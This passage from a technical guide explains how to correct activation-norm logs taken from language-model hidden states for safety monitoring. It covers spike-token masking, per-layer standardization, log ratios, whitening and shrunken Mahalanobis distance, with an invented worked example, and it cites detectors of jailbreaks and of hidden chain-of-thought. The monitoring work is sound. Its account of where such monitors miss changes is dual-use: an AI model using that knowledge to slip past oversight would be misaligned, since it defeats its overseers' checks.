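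A milder option is to divide all of a layer's activations by one constant, which preserves the differences in norm between tokens that RMSNorm removes. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which trained a collection of autoencoders on Gemma 2, dropped beginning, end and padding tokens, then scaled each layer's activations to a mean squared norm of 1 because raw norms can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and recording sites.

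### Comparing a layer with its own baseline

For monitoring, a log ratio does the same job as the *Gemma Scope* constant and is easier to read:

r(l) = ln(m(l) / b(l))

Here m(l) is the input's median token size at layer l, and b(l) is the usual median at that layer in the reference sample. As in the GPT-2 XL example, a 10% rise gives 0.095 at every layer.

Any spike or outlier dimension still in m(l) also affects the ratio. Comparing ratios across layers also assumes that the layers are equally variable, which they may not be. If the standard deviation for harmless texts is 2% at one layer and 15% at another, a 10% rise is about five standard deviations at the first and less than one at the second. Dividing r(l) by its standard deviation in the reference sample corrects for this difference.

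### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

Standardization treats dimensions separately, so a group that rises and falls together still counts several times. Whitening also removes the correlations. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, estimate the mean μ and covariance Σ once, split Σ into eigenvectors E and a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues D, and compute

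y_t = (D + εI)^(−1/2) Eᵀ (h_t − μ)

with a small ε for numerical stability. If ε is zero, the squared length of y_t is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a hidden state is given the normal spread in every direction:

M²(h_t) = (h_t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h_t − μ)

Whitening raised the accuracy of simple classifiers on single autoencoder features from 0.757 to 0.812 in one of the two designs that Sarawatula and Klindt tested. The share of variance the autoencoders explained fell from 0.813 to 0.772. Sarawatula and Klindt note that whitening gives every direction equal importance, including directions that may be noise.

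A bigger obstacle for monitoring is the number of samples. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 1,000 samples, at least 3,097 directions have no variance at all in the sample, and the distance is undefined. Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with a mixture:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ) S + λ (tr(S) / d) I

Here tr(S) is the sum of the variances, λ is between 0 and 1, and the second term gives every direction the average variance. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that robust covariance estimates consistently beat the plain estimate when there were few examples. Even a small problem can need a lot of shrinkage. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a covariance for six features from 150 rows, some with missing values, and a standard formula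 set λ at 0.79 in one case. The paper reports λ with the result, which is good practice because the correlations have no effect at λ = 1.

Massive activations can make both ε and the shrinkage term much larger than the variance in most directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction holds 99.87% of the variance, and the remaining 3,583 directions each hold on average less than a millionth of the total. Delisle and Tan set ε to a ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, which is about 275 times that average. Their whitening therefore scaled down the strongest direction but left most others in their original proportions. This may be why whitening reduced the error outside the strongest direction by 39.4%, close to the 37.6% reduction from removing that direction. Shrinkage with λ = 0.05 would have a similar effect, because its second term is about 38 times the average variance of the other directions.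 Masking and standardization should therefore come before the covariance estimate.

*TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, projects hidden states onto their main directions, then measures Mahalanobis distances to benign and malicious examples with a shrunken covariance. With fewer dimensions, the covariance can be estimated from fewer samples, but a projection fitted on raw states could retain mostly artefacts. For telemetry, it is simpler to calculate the distance directly on the log ratios. With 32 layers, the covariance has only 528 distinct entries, and the distance accounts for the strong correlation between neighbouring layers.

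### From naive log to corrected log

An operator who wants to monitor the size of ordinary tokens can apply the corrections in this order:

1. Convert the hidden states to 32-bit numbers and discard padding.
2. Find spike tokens in the raw values and record their number, position and size.
3. Mask those tokens in every layer.
4. Standardize each dimension with the stored reference statistics for that layer.
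5. Take the root mean square (RMS) of each remaining token.
6. Take the median over tokens.
7. Take the log ratio to the layer's baseline.

RMSNorm is not on the list, because it would remove the size that step 5 measures.

This example uses an invented model with four dimensions and two layers. Dimension 1 is an outlier dimension, and dimension 2 has a massive activation at token 1, the BOS token. Ordinary values are four times as large in the late layer as in the early layer. In the early layer, the reference means are (20, 0, 0, 0) and the standard deviations are (2, 1, 1, 1). In the late layer, the means are (80, 0, 0, 0) and the standard deviations are (8, 4, 4, 4).

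| Token | Early layer, text A | Late layer, text A | Late layer, text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BOS) | (20, 1000, 1, −1) | (80, 1000, 4, −4) | (80, 990, 4, −4) |
| 2 | (22, 1, −1, 1) | (88, 4, −4, 4) | (88, 4, −8, 8) |
| 3 | (18, −1, 1, 1) | (72, −4, 4, 4) | (72, −4, 8, 8) |
| 4 | (22, −1, −1, −1) | (88, −4, −4, −4) | (88, −4, −8, −8) |
| 5 | (18, 1, 1, −1) | (72, 4, 4, −4) | (72, 4, 8, −8) |

Text B's massive activation is 1% smaller than text A's in both layers, which is well within normal variation. The real change is in the late layer, where dimensions 3 and 4 are double their values in text A at every ordinary token.

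| Statistic | Early, A | Early, B | Late, A | Late, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance over all tokens and dimensions | 47,077 | 46,136 | 46,724 | 45,818 |
| Average token norm | 216.1 | 214.1 | 264.9 | 263.4 |
| Median norm, token 1 masked | 20.1 | 20.1 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Median RMS after masking and standardizing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Log ratio to a baseline of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

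The first two rows are the naive log. For text B, the variance is about 2% lower in both layers and the average norm is up to 1% lower, so the log doesn't show that anything grew, or in which layer. Masking token 1 reveals a 0.7% rise in the late layer, which is still easy to overlook because dimension 1 dominates every norm. The change is clear only after standardization, as a 58% rise in the late layer alone.

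For example, standardization turns token 2's late-layer state into (1, 1, −1, 1) in text A and (1, 1, −2, 2) in text B. The root mean squares of these vectors are 1 and √2.5, or about 1.58. RMSNorm would not have revealed the change, because the cosine between the two raw vectors is 0.998 and dividing each vector by its length does not alter it.

The correction also prevents a false alarm. Suppose token 4 of text A is instead a full stop with a value of 300 in dimension 2 at both layers. The average norm rises by 26% in the early layer and 17% in the late one, but the log ratio stays at zero once the mask removes that token.

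This variant also shows why step 3 applies the mask in every layer. With a cutoff of five times the median norm, the full stop is flagged in the early layer, where its norm is 14 times the median. In the late layer the ratio is only 3.5, so a separate mask for each layer would miss it there. A shared mask discards some ordinary states from tokens that become sinks only in later layers, but it ensures that every layer's figure covers the same tokens.

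### Keeping spike size and sink count in the log

Masked tokens should have their own columns for the number of spike tokens, their positions, the largest value and its dimension. If attention weights are available, another column can record the number of attention sinks.

These numbers can reveal a missing BOS token, a new template or a long run of one word, which masking alone would hide. If the mask removes more than half of an input's tokens, the log should record the corrected value as missing rather than normal.

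Delisle and Tan used the same principle to fix autoencoders. They removed the strongest direction before training, stored each token's value along it as one extra number, and added it back at the end. In Qwen2.5-7B this reduced the error on everything else by 34%, and the language model still received its massive activations. Separate columns likewise let a monitor keep the spike without it hiding the ordinary tokens.

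### Checks before relying on the log

Input length is the easiest thing to test. An operator can log a passage alone, then with increasing amounts of harmless text after it, and compare the figures for the shared tokens and for each whole input. In a pre-norm model that reads from left to right, the figures for the shared tokens should change only by rounding error. The corrected figure for the whole input should stay within its usual range. Position masks can fail this test. Delisle and Tan skipped the first position in Pythia-160M, yet the strongest direction's share fell from 80% in 128-token chunks to 55% in 512-token chunks.

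Running the same texts with and without a BOS token tests whether the mask follows the spike. The Llama-3.1-8B rows in the first table show a failure, with 2.9% in one setting and 91.3% in the other. Changing the chat template but not the request tests the reference sample. If the corrected log shifts for harmless requests, each template needs its own means, standard deviations and baselines.

A log that never changes would pass all of these tests, so a known positive case is essential. The simplest is an artificial one, made by replacing each ordinary state h with μ + 1.1(h − μ) in a copy of the data. This should raise the log ratio by ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095. Multiplying h itself by 1.1 is a less clean test because it also shifts outlier dimensions away from their means. The operator should then try real examples of the behaviour, since a log can register an artificial change without carrying any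 safety signal.

Reblitz-Richardson adds that anyone reporting "no effect" should state the smallest effect the measurement could have detected. If the log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05 on harmless texts and the alarm is set at three standard deviations, the ratio for a typical text would have to rise by about 16% to trigger it.

Finally, the operator should present the raw and corrected results side by side. In a model without dominant dimensions, they should lead to the same conclusion, as Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3. If they differ, the operator can find which correction is responsible by recalculating the result after each step. The operator should repeat all these checks after any change to the model, its precision or its template.

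| Statistic | Artefact that distorts it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Average token norm | Spike tokens, diluted by text length | Mask spike tokens, take the median, log the spike count |
| Variance over all tokens and dimensions | Spike tokens and outlier dimensions | Mask, then standardize each dimension |
| Mean over dimensions | Signs of a few large values | Standardize, or leave this statistic out |
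| Norm compared between layers | Norm growth | Log ratio to each layer's baseline |
| Layer with the largest jump | Step-up and step-down blocks | Compare with the usual jump and with random tokens |
| Maximum norm over a generated text | Late sinks and text length | Record the token and dimension, add a high percentile after masking |
| Cosine similarity to a reference vector | Outlier dimensions | Standardize both vectors, or compare ranks |
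| Participation ratio | Large dimensions that vary together | Mask sinks, standardize, compare with shuffled data |
| Matrix entropy of one input | One token with a large norm | Mask it, or give all tokens equal length before any centring |
| Mahalanobis distance | Too few samples, one dominant direction | Mask and standardize first, use fewer dimensions, report λ |
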